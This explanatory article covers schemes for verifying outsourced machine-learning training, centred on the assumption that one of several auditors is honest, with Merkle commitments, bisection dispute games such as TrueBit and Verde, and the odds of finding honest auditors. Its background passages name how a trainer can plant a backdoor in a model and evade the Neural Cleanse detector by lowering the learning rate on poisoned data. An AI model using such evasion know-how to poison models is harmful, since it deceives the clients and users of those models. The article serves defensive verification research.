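# The one-honest-auditor assumption in verifying AI training: what it guarantees and when it fails

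## Background: checking a training run that someone else carried out

Some schemes for checking outsourced machine-learning training rely on the one-honest-auditor assumption. In these schemes, a client pays a trainer to train a model, then asks several auditors to repeat the training and compare their results with the trainer's. The assumption is that at least one of the n auditors is honest. It places no condition on the others, who may be lazy, bribed or secretly owned by the trainer. Authors often shorten it to "1-of-n". The assumption is attractive because the client does not need to know which auditor is honest or rely on most of them being honest.

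The idea comes from cryptography, where Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same computation to several parties and a referee with little computing power finds the right answer if at least one of them is honest. It spread through optimistic rollups, which compute transactions outside a blockchain and accept the results unless someone challenges them. Celestia, a blockchain project, says in its glossary entry *Honest minority assumption* that a rollup is safe only if at least one honest participant monitors it and submits proof of any fraud.

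### Why clients delegate training, and what a trainer can do

Training a large model takes accelerator hardware, which most organisations do not own, and staff who know how to run it. In fields such as healthcare and finance, organisations usually take an existing open model and train it further on their own data, and the cost of accelerators often leads them to use a cloud provider even for this smaller job (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *OVIG*). A company that wants its own version of a proprietary model such as GPT or Gemini must send its data to the provider, and it can use the finished model only through an interface, without seeing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See*). Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of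 an education start-up that pays a provider to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the start-up's teaching material.

The client knows what data it sent and can test the model it gets back, but it can't observe the training. The simplest fraud is to train less than the client paid for. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the client orders three epochs (full passes through the data) over 100,000 samples and receives a model that has seen 50,000 samples once. The provider has done a sixth of the work, yet the model may be good enough to pass rough checks. A provider can also start from a cheaper base model than the contract names, or change the data. The worst case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger, such as a particular phrase. A single malicious employee could plant one by adding examples to the training set before the run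 and deleting them afterwards.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) distinguishes lazy trainers, who want to save computation, from malicious ones, who want to change the model. The difference matters for any check that covers only part of a run, because a lazy trainer has to skip much of the work before the saving is worth the risk, while a malicious one may succeed by interfering with a small part.

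Testing the finished model catches some of this, but not reliably. A benchmark score is an average over ordinary inputs, and a backdoored model behaves normally on those. Su and colleagues built an attack that changed a model's predictions on chosen targets while leaving its overall benchmark performance almost the same. Tools that search a finished model for backdoors are also unreliable, because they depend on guesses about what a backdoor looks like. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, looks for small triggers. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments that a trainer could evade it just by lowering the learning rate on the backdoored data.

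That leaves checking the process itself. The trainer could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right computation, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as the original run. Someone can also repeat the training and compare the results. Repeating all of it at least doubles the computation required, so some researchers have recently looked for ways to use less. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer keep a running record of short fingerprints of the model, and a trusted verifier has only a random sample of that record replayed. The 1-of-n schemes keep the full rerun but are designed to require less trust.

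### The parties and a running example

Four roles recur. The trainer runs the training and may cheat. The client ordered the model and wants to know whether the trainer did what they agreed. An auditor reruns all or part of the training and compares the results. If the trainer and auditor disagree, a referee decides who is right. Srivastava and colleagues call the referee the judge, and allow it to penalise either the trainer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. The referee has little computing power. If the client had a trusted referee that could rerun the whole job, it could have asked that referee to train the model in the first place. In *Verde*, the client can act as the referee.

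An auditor is "honest" here if it follows the protocol, which includes doing the check and reporting what it finds. An auditor that would never lie but fails to do the rerun does not count as honest.

The auditor compares the trainer's run with a specification that fixes in advance everything that could affect the outcome: code, data, data order, settings, starting weights and random seeds. Without a specification, the auditor has nothing definite to compare the run with. In ordinary scientific practice, two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights produce different, equally valid models (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026, *SciCheck*). Fixing the starting weights and seeds removes that source of variation.

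Suppose a client orders a fine-tuning job of 100,000 steps, each of which updates the weights once using one batch of data. The trainer follows the specification at every step except step 61,000, where it replaces the prescribed batch with one of its own. The client hires five auditors. One is honest, and the other four will report no problems whatever happened. The client does not know which auditor is honest.

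### Checkpoints, hashes and Merkle trees

The auditor could compare its final weights with the trainer's, but a mismatch would show only that the two runs diverged, not where. Both parties therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the training state after certain steps. This state includes the weights and any data kept by the optimizer, the procedure that turns each batch into an update. Common optimizers such as Adam carry running averages from one step to the next, so two parties with equal weights but different averages would diverge at the following step. Arun and colleagues include the optimizer's state in the checkpoint for this reason, while Srivastava and colleagues record only the weights.

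Checkpoints are large, so the parties exchange hashes of them instead. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 32-bit precision, the weights take about 32 gigabytes and Adam's state takes about 64 more. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Equal data always give equal hashes, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so the parties can assume that checkpoints with matching hashes are the same. A mismatch doesn't show how far apart the two runs are, because a difference in the last bit of a single weight changes the hash as thoroughly as a different model would.

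A Merkle tree bundles many hashes into one. To keep the example small, let the trainer save only four checkpoints, after steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, and write h₁ to h₄ for their hashes. The trainer hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The trainer cannot replace any of the four checkpoints without changing the root, so handing over these 32 bytes commits it to the whole list. It can also prove that a single checkpoint belongs to the list without showing the others. For example, to prove that the checkpoint after step 75,000 belongs, the trainer reveals that checkpoint, h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone can then compute h₃, h₃₄ and the root, and check whether the result matches the root the trainer handed over. A proof needs two extra hashes for a list of four checkpoints and ten for a list of 1,024, because the number grows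 only with the logarithm of the list's length.

The honest auditor in the example builds a tree in the same way from its own rerun. Its h₁ and h₂ match the trainer's because nothing had gone wrong by step 50,000. The foreign batch at step 61,000 changed the weights that every later step built on, so h₃, h₄ and the root differ. The auditor compares the two roots to see that the runs differ, then compares the nodes one level down to see that the first difference came after step 50,000. A dispute procedure then narrows the search until the referee has something small enough to check itself.

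### What the 1-of-n claim says

Srivastava and colleagues write in their security analysis that, as long as one of n auditors is honest, "any attack from a malicious trainer ...". This includes attacks of this kind that nobody has thought of yet, because the auditor does not look for signs of any particular attack. But the guarantee applies only when the weights diverge from those that an honest rerun of the specification produces. If the client's own data already contained poisoned examples, an obedient trainer and an honest auditor would produce the same bad model.

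Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two properties that a check on training should have: soundness, meaning that it seldom accepts dishonest work, and completeness, meaning that it seldom rejects honest work. The 1-of-n claim concerns soundness, so it doesn't protect the trainer. A dishonest auditor can still accuse a trainer who did everything right, and a scheme needs a way to reject such accusations.

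The same paper also describes the auditor as a "trusted 3rd-party", and lists among its limitations that all parties must trust it. This seems to conflict with an assumption under which all auditors but one may be corrupt. The number of auditors probably explains part of the conflict. If a client uses only one auditor (n = 1), assuming that at least one is honest means trusting that auditor. Confidentiality explains another part. An auditor who reruns the job sees the weights, so a trainer who fine-tunes a closed model has to trust each auditor not to leak them, even where nobody has to trust the auditor's verdict.

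### Detecting an error and obtaining the correct model

Srivastava and colleagues promise that the client can detect a wrongly trained model, but not that it will get a correct one. The client can use evidence of where the runs diverged to refuse the model or take the trainer to court, but in the running example it still has a model that was trained on a foreign batch.

*Verde* offers the stronger guarantee that the client obtains the correct result if any one provider is honest. The client gives the complete job to several providers, and each returns a finished model or a binding commitment to one. If they all agree, the client accepts the common result. If they disagree, the referee eliminates wrong results until one remains, and an honest provider's result always survives. This guarantee is stronger because the honest provider has done the whole job and holds the correct weights. An auditor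 who reruns everything also holds them and could hand them over if the contract allows it. An auditor who stops at the first mismatch, or who checks only part of the run, can expose the trainer but has no correct model to replace the trainer's.

Both guarantees fail when nobody is honest. Under detection, the client receives no truthful complaint. In *Verde*, dishonest providers who return different results still expose one another until only one is left, and the client accepts that provider's wrong result, which has survived a dispute. If the providers coordinate on one wrong result, no dispute takes place.

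### The argument as five premises

The assumption that one auditor is honest does not yield detection by itself. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. At least one of the n auditors is honest.
2. That auditor actually reruns the training.
3. Honest reruns of the same specification give identical results.
4. The cheating changes the result relative to the specification.
5. The auditor has the data it needs, and the referee settles its complaint correctly and in time.

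In the running example, the fifth auditor has the data and reruns the training. Since honest reruns agree, its checkpoints are the ones the specification determines. The trainer's checkpoint after step 75,000 differs because the foreign batch changed the weights. Different checkpoints have different hashes, so the roots differ too. The auditor notices and, being honest, complains, and the referee upholds the complaint. The four favourable reports play no part in this reasoning, so their number does not matter.

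The second premise is strictly part of the first, since an honest auditor by definition does the check, but it needs separate mention because it fails for other reasons. Bribery makes an auditor dishonest in the ordinary sense, whereas an auditor who doesn't want to deceive anyone may still skip an expensive rerun because it expects to find nothing. A partial rerun can also miss the problem. If the auditor replays 1,000 of the 100,000 steps at random, each from the state the trainer recorded just before it, there is a 1% chance that step 61,000 is among them. Every other step would pass, since the trainer followed the specification from the altered weights onward.

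Honest reruns do not always agree on ordinary hardware. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA graphics processor, with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings, and got different weights on each. They fix this by having the trainer log certain rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. Without some fix, an honest auditor using a different type of processor would find a mismatch in every run, even when the trainer was honest.

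A client who doubts that at least one auditor is honest can hire more auditors, since fifty are more likely than five to include an honest one. But more auditors don't help if the specification gives different results on different machines, if the cheating leaves the result unchanged, or if the referee rules too late.

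## How one honest auditor proves that the trainer cheated

In the running example, the honest auditor's rerun produces a different Merkle root from the trainer's, while the other four auditors vouch for the trainer. The referee can't repeat 100,000 training steps to see who is right, and a majority vote would favour the trainer. In refereed delegation, the trainer and the honest auditor instead narrow their dispute to a piece of work small enough for the referee to do.

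Canetti, Riva and Rothblum worked out the general protocol, which needs only one honest server among several, in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). They call it refereed delegation in the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). It works for any efficiently computable function, and the only cryptography it needs is a collision-resistant hash function, meaning one for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length of the computation. They wrote the protocol for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer, then adapted it to ordinary x86 processors and tested Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, on live cloud servers. The journal version also gives a single-round protocol that is secure even against servers with unlimited computing power, but it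 works only for a restricted class of highly parallel computations. The schemes for verifying training descend from the hash-based protocol.

### Refereed games

The idea of learning the truth from two parties who contradict each other is older than cloud computing. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied refereed games, in which two players with unlimited computing power receive the same input. One claims that the input has a certain property, the other denies it, and a referee with limited time (polynomial in the length of the input) has to decide between them. According to *Class Description*, an entry from a catalogue of complexity classes, Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that such a referee can settle every problem a computer could solve in exponential time, which is far more than it could settle alone. Part of this power comes from keeping the referee's random choices secret. If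 the players can see them, the referee can settle only the problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Real servers have limited computing power, so a practical protocol must not require an honest server to do much more work than the computation itself. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum achieve this by assuming that dishonest servers also have limited power, since a server with unlimited power could find hash collisions. In return, the referee needs no secrets, and the parties can exchange all their messages in public.

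Papers on refereed games usually describe the players as competing, while papers on delegating computation usually describe one server as honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the same setup to choosing the better of two machine-learning models, and allows either description: only one player can win, or one player is honest. It adds that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both players are strategic, provided that their goals are opposed. In an audit of training, the goals can easily be aligned instead. A trainer and an auditor it pays want the same verdict, so competition between them cannot replace the assumption that one of them is honest.

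### Why the liar loses

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) gives a small example of the principle. It describes TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations that are too heavy for the Ethereum blockchain. At the centre of TrueBit is a dispute procedure called the verification game. Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum and say they later found it independently.

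Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of products. For example, the row (1, 2, 3) and the column (4, 5, 6) give 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. If the trainer claims 33, the auditor objects and lists its running totals: 0, 4, 14, 32. The trainer must then name a wrong step from one total to the next, and it loses because every step is right. If the trainer correctly claims 32 and a lying auditor objects, the auditor's totals must start at 0 and end at some number other than 32, so at least one step is wrong. If the auditor lists 0, 4, 13, 31, the trainer points to the second step, because 4 + 10 is not 13. In both cases the referee checks only the step the trainer names, which takes one multiplication and one addition however long the row is.

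For training, saved states take the place of running totals. Write S₀ for the starting state and Sₜ for the state after t correctly executed steps, so that

Sₜ = Fₜ(Sₜ₋₁)

where Fₜ is training step t with its prescribed batch. The honest auditor can compute H(Sₜ), the hash of the true state, for any t. The trainer claims a hash xₜ for each t, which may be true or false. The specification fixes the starting state, so x₀ = H(S₀). The final results differ, so x_T ≠ H(S_T), where T is the total number of steps. The search then runs as follows:

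1. The referee keeps two step numbers, a and b, such that the parties agree on the hash after step a and disagree on the hash after step b. At the outset a = 0 and b = T.
2. Both parties state their hash for a step m halfway between a and b.
3. If the hashes match, m becomes the new a. If they differ, m becomes the new b.
4. The parties repeat this until b = a + 1.
5. The referee obtains the state after step a from either party, checks that its hash is the agreed one, runs step b, and compares the hash of the outcome with the two claims.

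The trainer's answers cannot break the condition in the first line. If the trainer gives the true hash for the midpoint, the search moves to later steps, and if it gives a false one, the search moves to earlier steps. Its answers can change which step the search ends at, but that step always has an agreed, true beginning and a disputed end. Inventing hashes during the search does not help the trainer, because the end points are already fixed. Staying silent doesn't help either, because in TrueBit a party that misses the deadline for a move loses at once.

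The auditor cannot lose, because all of its claims are true. The starting state that both sides agree on is therefore the true state after step a, and when the referee reruns step b, it gets the auditor's hash. A trainer who invents hashes may create several places where agreement turns into disagreement, but the search needs to find only one.

The function Fₜ must be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state produces the same bits on the auditor's machine and on the referee's. Otherwise two honest parties could dispute a step that both performed correctly, and the referee's rerun would favour whichever party had hardware more like the referee's. Arun and colleagues built a library of reproducible operators, RepOps, to prevent this.

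The procedure needs collision-resistant hashes because it treats matching hashes as matching states. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe how a trainer could cheat without them. Suppose the trainer finds two fake states that have the same hashes as two consecutive true states, and the second fake state correctly follows from the first. The auditor accepts both hashes because they match its own. The referee, shown the fake states, confirms that the first leads to the second and dismisses the auditor's justified complaint. Longer hashes make such collisions less likely. The parties could also publish the complete states, which would be much more expensive, or the referee could check more than one step at the end.

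### Seventeen rounds or three

In the running example, repeatedly halving the 100,000 steps finds the foreign batch at step 61,000 in 17 rounds, because 100,000 lies between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). The parties first compare their checkpoints after step 50,000, which match, and then those after steps 75,000 and 62,500, which do not. After six rounds, the disputed range runs from step 60,937 to step 62,500. The last three rounds compare the checkpoints after step 61,000 (different), step 60,998 (the same) and step 60,999 (the same). The parties now agree on the state after step 60,999 but disagree on the state after step 61,000.

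Each round must be long enough for both sides to compute and send their answers, so TrueBit reduces the number of rounds by having the trainer post several evenly spaced hashes in each. The auditor replies with the number of the first hash that differs from its own. With c hashes per round, a computation of t steps takes log t / log c rounds. For 100,000 steps and 100 hashes per round, this is 2.5, or three rounds in practice.

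| Round | Disputed range | Checkpoints compared | First mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | steps 0 to 100,000 | every 1,000 steps | after step 61,000 |
| 2 | steps 60,000 to 61,000 | every 10 steps | after step 61,000 |
| 3 | steps 60,990 to 61,000 | every step | after step 61,000 |

If each side had a day for each move, the dispute would last six days instead of 34. In exchange, the trainer sends a little more data, 210 hashes (just under 7 kilobytes) instead of 17. The extra data matters on a blockchain, where every participant stores what the parties post, but hardly matters if the client referees in private.

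### Choosing a unit of work for the final check

TrueBit's search narrows the dispute to a single step of a simple processor. The referee can check that step without the machine's whole memory, because the trainer supplies the few memory cells the step touches, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the states before and after it. This suits TrueBit because its referee is the entire network of Ethereum miners, which can do very little work per dispute.

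Searching for the disputed step instruction by instruction does not suit neural networks. *TAO* (2025), which proposes its own dispute procedure for them, reports that optimistic rollups such as Arbitrum search this way on a simulated processor, but that existing simulators cannot step through the programs that run on graphics processors. Even a run of 10²⁰ instructions would need only 67 halvings, but the parties would have to do the training on a machine that can pause and record its state after any instruction, and the hardware that makes training affordable doesn't work this way.

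The search above stops at a whole training step, which is too much for the referee to check. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the referee would have to receive a checkpoint of about 96 gigabytes and have more memory than that to run the step. *Verde* therefore places the final check at a single operator, such as one matrix multiplication, out of the many that make up a training step.

### How Verde finds the step and the operator

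*Verde* searches in two phases. The first finds the training step at which the two parties diverged. Each party could hash its state after every step and hand over the complete list, but hashing takes time. Arun and colleagues found that it took about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which would add up to more than 17 days over 100,000 steps.

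So the parties save only a few checkpoints during training, say 20. In a dispute, they send their checkpoint hashes to the referee, who finds the first mismatch. Both parties then rerun the segment between the last checkpoint on which they agree and the first on which they differ, saving another 20 checkpoints. They repeat this until the segment is one step long. In each round, they send all their hashes at once instead of using binary search, because this is quicker for fewer than 100 hashes.

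The second phase finds the operator. *Verde* represents a training step as a graph, in which each node is an operator and the connections show which results feed into which later operators. The graph covers the forward pass, in which the model processes the batch, the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and the optimizer's update of the weights. Both parties list the nodes in the same fixed order. For each node they record:

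- which nodes its inputs come from and where its outputs go;
- the operator and its settings;
- the hash of each input tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix);
- the hash of each output tensor.

Each party hashes every node's record and sends the list of hashes to the referee, who looks for the first node where the hashes differ. The two parties then reveal their full records for that node.

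*Verde* defines a checkpoint so that a trainer cannot give one account of its work in the first phase and another in the second. The hash that a party submits in the first phase is the root of a Merkle tree over the node records of the latest training step. When the party sends its list of node hashes, the referee recomputes the root and checks that it equals the one submitted earlier. The records include the hashes of the updated weights, so the root also commits the party to the new state of the model.

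### What the referee has to decide

The two records differ in at least one field, and how the referee settles the dispute depends on which one.

If the records show different operators or connections, one party has built the wrong graph. The referee knows the model the client ordered, so it can see which party departed from it. This would catch a trainer that left out a layer, for example.

If the records show different hashes for an input, the referee traces where the input came from. If it is a weight matrix from the checkpoint at the start of the step, the referee asks each party for a Merkle proof that its version belongs to that checkpoint, whose root both parties agree on. Only the honest party can provide one. If the input is the output of an earlier node, its hash is already in a record that both parties have accepted, because the search stopped at the first difference and they agree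 on all earlier nodes. The referee does no machine-learning computation in either case.

The referee has to calculate only when the operator and all inputs match but the outputs differ. It receives the input tensors from the parties, checks them against the agreed hashes, and runs the operator. If the operator is too large, the referee can split it into smaller ones and continue the search among those.

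In the running example, the trainer and the auditor first differ at the node that brings the batch for step 61,000 into the graph, so the dispute ends without this last kind of check. The referee in *Verde* has access to the client's training data, so it can hash the prescribed batch and see that the auditor used it and the trainer did not. Anyone else with the specification can repeat the comparison later.

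### What a dispute costs

If the parties save N checkpoints at each level, then each of them repeats a fraction

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the training during a dispute. Arun and colleagues put this at under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100. In the running example with N = 100, a party reruns 1,000 steps and then 10 more. With N = 20, it reruns 5,000 steps, then 250, then 13.

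Saving computation this way requires more storage, because each party must keep the checkpoints from which it may have to restart. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weights take up a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100. Including Adam's state triples these figures.

All of this is in addition to the full rerun that reveals the mismatch. The auditor has to do that rerun whether or not a dispute follows, while the extra few per cent arise only in a dispute. A trainer who expects to lose therefore has little reason to start one, and normally the referee only compares two hashes.

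The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. Arun and colleagues point out that it can be split into multiplications of a matrix by a single vector, each of which takes dozens of megabytes even for long texts, an amount an ordinary laptop could handle. These figures are estimates from the design. The paper's benchmarks measure how much the reproducible operators slow down training, but not how long a complete dispute takes.

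A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, would be a natural referee for parties who trust nobody in particular, but it can do much less than a laptop. *Verde* assumes that the referee holds the entire program and can perform large operations such as matrix multiplications, so according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) it is not directly suitable for smart contracts. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that Ethereum's virtual machine lacks built-in floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks use, and they leave an Ethereum version of *Verde* to future work. The survey also describes OPML, which first locates the disputed part of the program and then translates it into simple processor commands that are small enough to check on a blockchain.

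### What Gensyn says it has deployed

Most of the researchers who wrote *Verde* work at Gensyn, a company that builds a network for sharing machine-learning computation. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that the company has deployed Verde and RepOps in Judge, a system in which AI models evaluate answers or settle questions. Several providers run the same evaluation, and if their results differ, the dispute procedure finds the operator that caused the difference. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes the first application as a game in which AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence appears piece by piece, and Judge then decides which answer is correct. In April 2026 Gensyn launched Delphi, a platform for prediction markets where what the company calls "verifiable AI models" settle the outcomes.

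These are Gensyn's own statements, and neither of its posts on Verde and Judge reports how many disputes have arisen or how they ended. The statements also concern the use of finished models. Gensyn names only Judge as a place where Verde is in use. An evaluation is a far smaller job than a training run and needs only the forward pass, so Judge's deployment is weak evidence that the first phase of the search works over 100,000 steps.

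For training, Gensyn proposes a variant that requires less computation. One provider does all the work and stores several checkpoints, and a second provider reruns a single randomly chosen interval between two of them. This gives up the guarantee that one honest auditor is enough, since even an honest one will probably miss cheating confined to a single interval. Gensyn relies instead on a penalty so much larger than the payment for the job that a rational trainer would not risk cheating. This may not deter a malicious trainer, even if it deters a lazy one.

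### When the auditor lies

The dispute procedure treats both parties alike, which protects an honest trainer. Suppose the trainer followed the specification, and an auditor working for a competitor accuses it of cheating. To support the accusation, the auditor has to submit a different result, and then hashes of the checkpoints that supposedly lead to it. Like the false running totals in the matrix example, these hashes begin at the agreed starting point but end at an incorrect result, so at least one transition between them doesn't follow the specification. The search finds one such transition, and the referee checks it and rules for the trainer.

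If the auditor invented every hash after step 40,000, for example, the two parties agree on the state after that step and disagree on the next. The auditor must produce node records for step 40,001 whose Merkle root equals the hash it submitted. If it picked that hash at random, it cannot produce such records and loses the dispute. If it prepared a consistent set of false records, they still contain a first false entry, such as a wrong output for some operator, and the referee exposes the error by running that operator. In TrueBit, the losing auditor pays for the resources its false alarm consumed.

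Even an innocent trainer must keep its checkpoints, answer on time and repeat up to 6% of the run, and a hostile auditor with enough money could start many disputes. The protection also depends on honest reruns giving the same result. An honest auditor whose hardware rounds differently will lose just as a lying one would, because the referee sees only that its output is wrong.

### More than two parties

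Arun and colleagues describe *Verde* for two parties and extend it to any number by repeating the procedure. Parties who submit the same result count as one. The referee picks two of the remaining results, runs a dispute between the parties who submitted them, and eliminates the result that loses. Disputes can run one after another or as a knockout tournament, with several at once. A correct result defended by an honest party never loses. Each dispute eliminates at least one result, so the referee needs at most k − 1 disputes to reduce k different results to one.

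In the running example, the four dishonest auditors endorse the trainer's root, so there are only two results and one dispute. The trainer loses the dispute, and its root is rejected despite the four endorsements. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) calls this "unanimous consensus", meaning that an unchallenged result stands but one honest person is enough to expose an error. If each dishonest auditor invented a different root, there would be six results and up to five disputes, which a tournament would settle in three rounds. The honest auditor might have to take part in every round, which would be more work, but the outcome would be the same.

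However, if equal results are counted as one, a dishonest auditor could sabotage the correct result by copying its root, volunteering to defend it and losing on purpose. A scheme for many parties therefore has to let every holder of a result defend it, so that one party's defeat does not eliminate the result for the others.

### When every party lies

In a version of the running example without the honest auditor, the client relies on the trainer and two dishonest auditors. The trainer still uses the foreign batch at step 61,000. One auditor departs from the specification at step 20,000 and the other at step 45,000, and all three submit different results.

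When the trainer and the auditor who went wrong at step 20,000 disagree, the search leads to that step. The trainer performed it correctly, so the auditor loses. The other auditor loses to the trainer over step 45,000 for the same reason. No one is left to contest step 61,000, so the client accepts the trainer's model even though it was trained on the foreign batch.

A dispute checks only one operation, the first on which the two parties differ, so no one examines what the winner did afterwards. Among liars who disagree, the one who departs from the specification last therefore wins. In general, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure exposes only k − 1 of k dishonest parties. If the last two liars go wrong at the same operation in different ways, however, the referee's rerun would match neither of them, and the referee could reject both. Parties who coordinate can easily avoid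 this.

The client can't distinguish this case from one in which an honest trainer has defeated two lying auditors. In both, it sees two exposed parties and one that has won every dispute. Winning every dispute is therefore evidence that the winner did the work correctly only if the client already has reason to believe that one of the parties was honest. A trainer that secretly controls the auditors could even tell a few of them to accuse it falsely and lose, so that its result appears to have survived a serious challenge.

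## One honest auditor, an honest majority or a single trusted verifier

The dispute procedure exposes a cheating trainer only if at least one auditor is honest. A client could instead hire one verifier it trusts, follow the majority of several auditors, or demand a mathematical proof from the trainer.

"Trust Models", a 2020 essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, offers a way to compare these three assumptions. It defines trust as relying on any assumption about how other people will behave. For a given system, it asks how many people have to behave as expected, out of how many, what would motivate them to do so, and how badly the system fails if they don't.

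Each model's short name comes from the answers to the first two questions. A single trusted verifier is "1 of 1", a majority vote is "N/2 of N", and a system that works if any one participant behaves is "1 of N". In a "0 of N" system, users check everything themselves. Buterin considers 1 of N much closer to 0 of N than to the other two, because a user can switch to someone else if the current helper disappears or turns dishonest.

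This reasoning applies better to blockchains than to training. In an optimistic rollup, a user who trusts nobody can become the honest participant. According to *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the usual argument for rollups is that this only requires running a program on a laptop. A client outsources training because it can't do the work itself, so it has to find an honest auditor among other people. It doesn't know which auditors are dishonest, so it can't switch away from them and has to engage all n at once.

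### Safety failures and liveness failures

To describe how badly a system fails, Buterin distinguishes safety failures from liveness failures. In a safety failure, something happens that the system was meant to prevent, such as a blockchain accepting an invalid block. In a liveness failure, people temporarily can't do something they want to, such as withdraw their coins. When auditors check a training run, a safety failure means the client accepts a wrongly trained model. A liveness failure means the client can't use a good model because the audit has stalled or someone has wrongly blocked the model.

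A system's safety and liveness may depend on the honesty of different people. Buterin says that an optimistic rollup's liveness depends on an honest operator, or an honest majority of a small group of operators, while its safety depends on an honest majority of the much larger group that maintains the underlying blockchain. He also says that every system that uses fraud proofs is 1 of N, which is consistent with this if the blockchain counts as the referee. A rollup needs one honest challenger to submit the proof of fraud, but a dishonest majority on the blockchain could ignore it.

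The 1-of-n claim for training has the same second condition. One auditor has to be honest, and the referee has to decide correctly.

The client usually also depends on the trainer for liveness, because an audit can't force the trainer to hand over the model. *Verde* avoids this by having several providers each run the whole training job, so that any honest one can supply the model.

### Five ways to check a run

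*Trust-efficient design*, a post on the research forum of the rollup Arbitrum, describes a trust assumption as a statement that if some party is dishonest, a particular bad outcome can happen. The five arrangements look like this when stated that way:

| Arrangement | Who must be honest | What can happen otherwise | Work beyond the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted verifier | The verifier | The client accepts a bad model or rejects a good one | One rerun, or less if the verifier checks a sample |
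| Majority vote | More than half of the auditors | The client accepts a bad model or rejects a good one | n reruns |
| 1-of-n with a referee | One auditor and the referee | Without an honest auditor, the client accepts a bad model; a dishonest referee can cause either error | n reruns, and a few per cent more for each dispute |
| Multi-prover proof | Nobody, but the provers must not communicate | Provers who communicate can get a bad model accepted | Proofs from at least two provers |
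| Cryptographic proof | Nobody | The trainer can still refuse to supply a proof; if the cryptography is broken, the client can accept a bad model | One proof, which usually takes far more computation than the run |

With five auditors, a majority vote and the 1-of-n scheme each require about six times the original computation, because the trainer and all five auditors do the whole job. Even in the 1-of-n scheme, the client can't pay only the honest auditor, because nobody knows which one that is. A single verifier who reruns everything only doubles the computation. A client who uses five auditors therefore pays for four extra reruns to reduce the risk of choosing the wrong verifier.

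### The chance that enough auditors are honest

Suppose that each auditor is honest with probability h, independently of the others, and that dishonest auditors always approve the trainer's work. All n auditors are dishonest with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, so

P(at least one is honest) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

For a majority vote among five, the client needs three, four or five honest auditors:

P(majority is honest) = 10h³(1 − h)² + 5h⁴(1 − h) + h⁵

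The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing three or four auditors out of five.

| Chance that each auditor is honest | Single verifier is honest | Majority of five is honest | At least one of five is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 83.7% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 96.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 16.3% | 83.2% |

When auditors are usually honest, the 1-of-n scheme and the majority vote are both more reliable than a single verifier. The 1-of-n scheme fails in about one audit in 400, and the majority vote in about one in six. When auditors are usually dishonest, a majority vote is less reliable than one auditor picked at random, but the 1-of-n scheme still works in five audits out of six.

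At h = 30%, going from five auditors to 15 raises the chance of having at least one honest auditor to 99.5%, but lowers the chance of an honest majority to 5%. Adding auditors always helps the 1-of-n scheme, but it helps a majority vote only if each auditor is more likely to be honest than not. The number of auditors needed for a 99% chance of including an honest one rises from four at h = 70% to 13 at h = 30% and 44 at h = 10%. Rerunning a large training job 44 times would cost more than most clients could justify.

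All of these figures assume that the auditors are independent. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, a post about blockchain protocols, warns that counting participants ensures safety only if their failures are neither coordinated nor correlated. If one company secretly owns all five auditors, the chance that at least one is honest falls back to h.

### False alarms without a referee

So far, the only error considered has been the acceptance of a bad model. A client can also reject a good one. Suppose the trainer did everything right, but each auditor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, through a software fault or a mistake in copying the specification, for example. If the client rejects the model whenever anyone complains, it wrongly rejects it with probability

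1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

With a majority vote, three auditors would have to make the mistake in the same run, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Adding auditors makes the any-alarm rule worse, and with 20 of them the client would reject 64% of good models.

The client would also learn very little from the alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 trainers cheat and the auditors catch all 10. About 224 of the 990 honest trainers would face at least one false alarm. Only 4% of the accused trainers would have cheated, and a client who knew this might start to ignore complaints, including justified ones.

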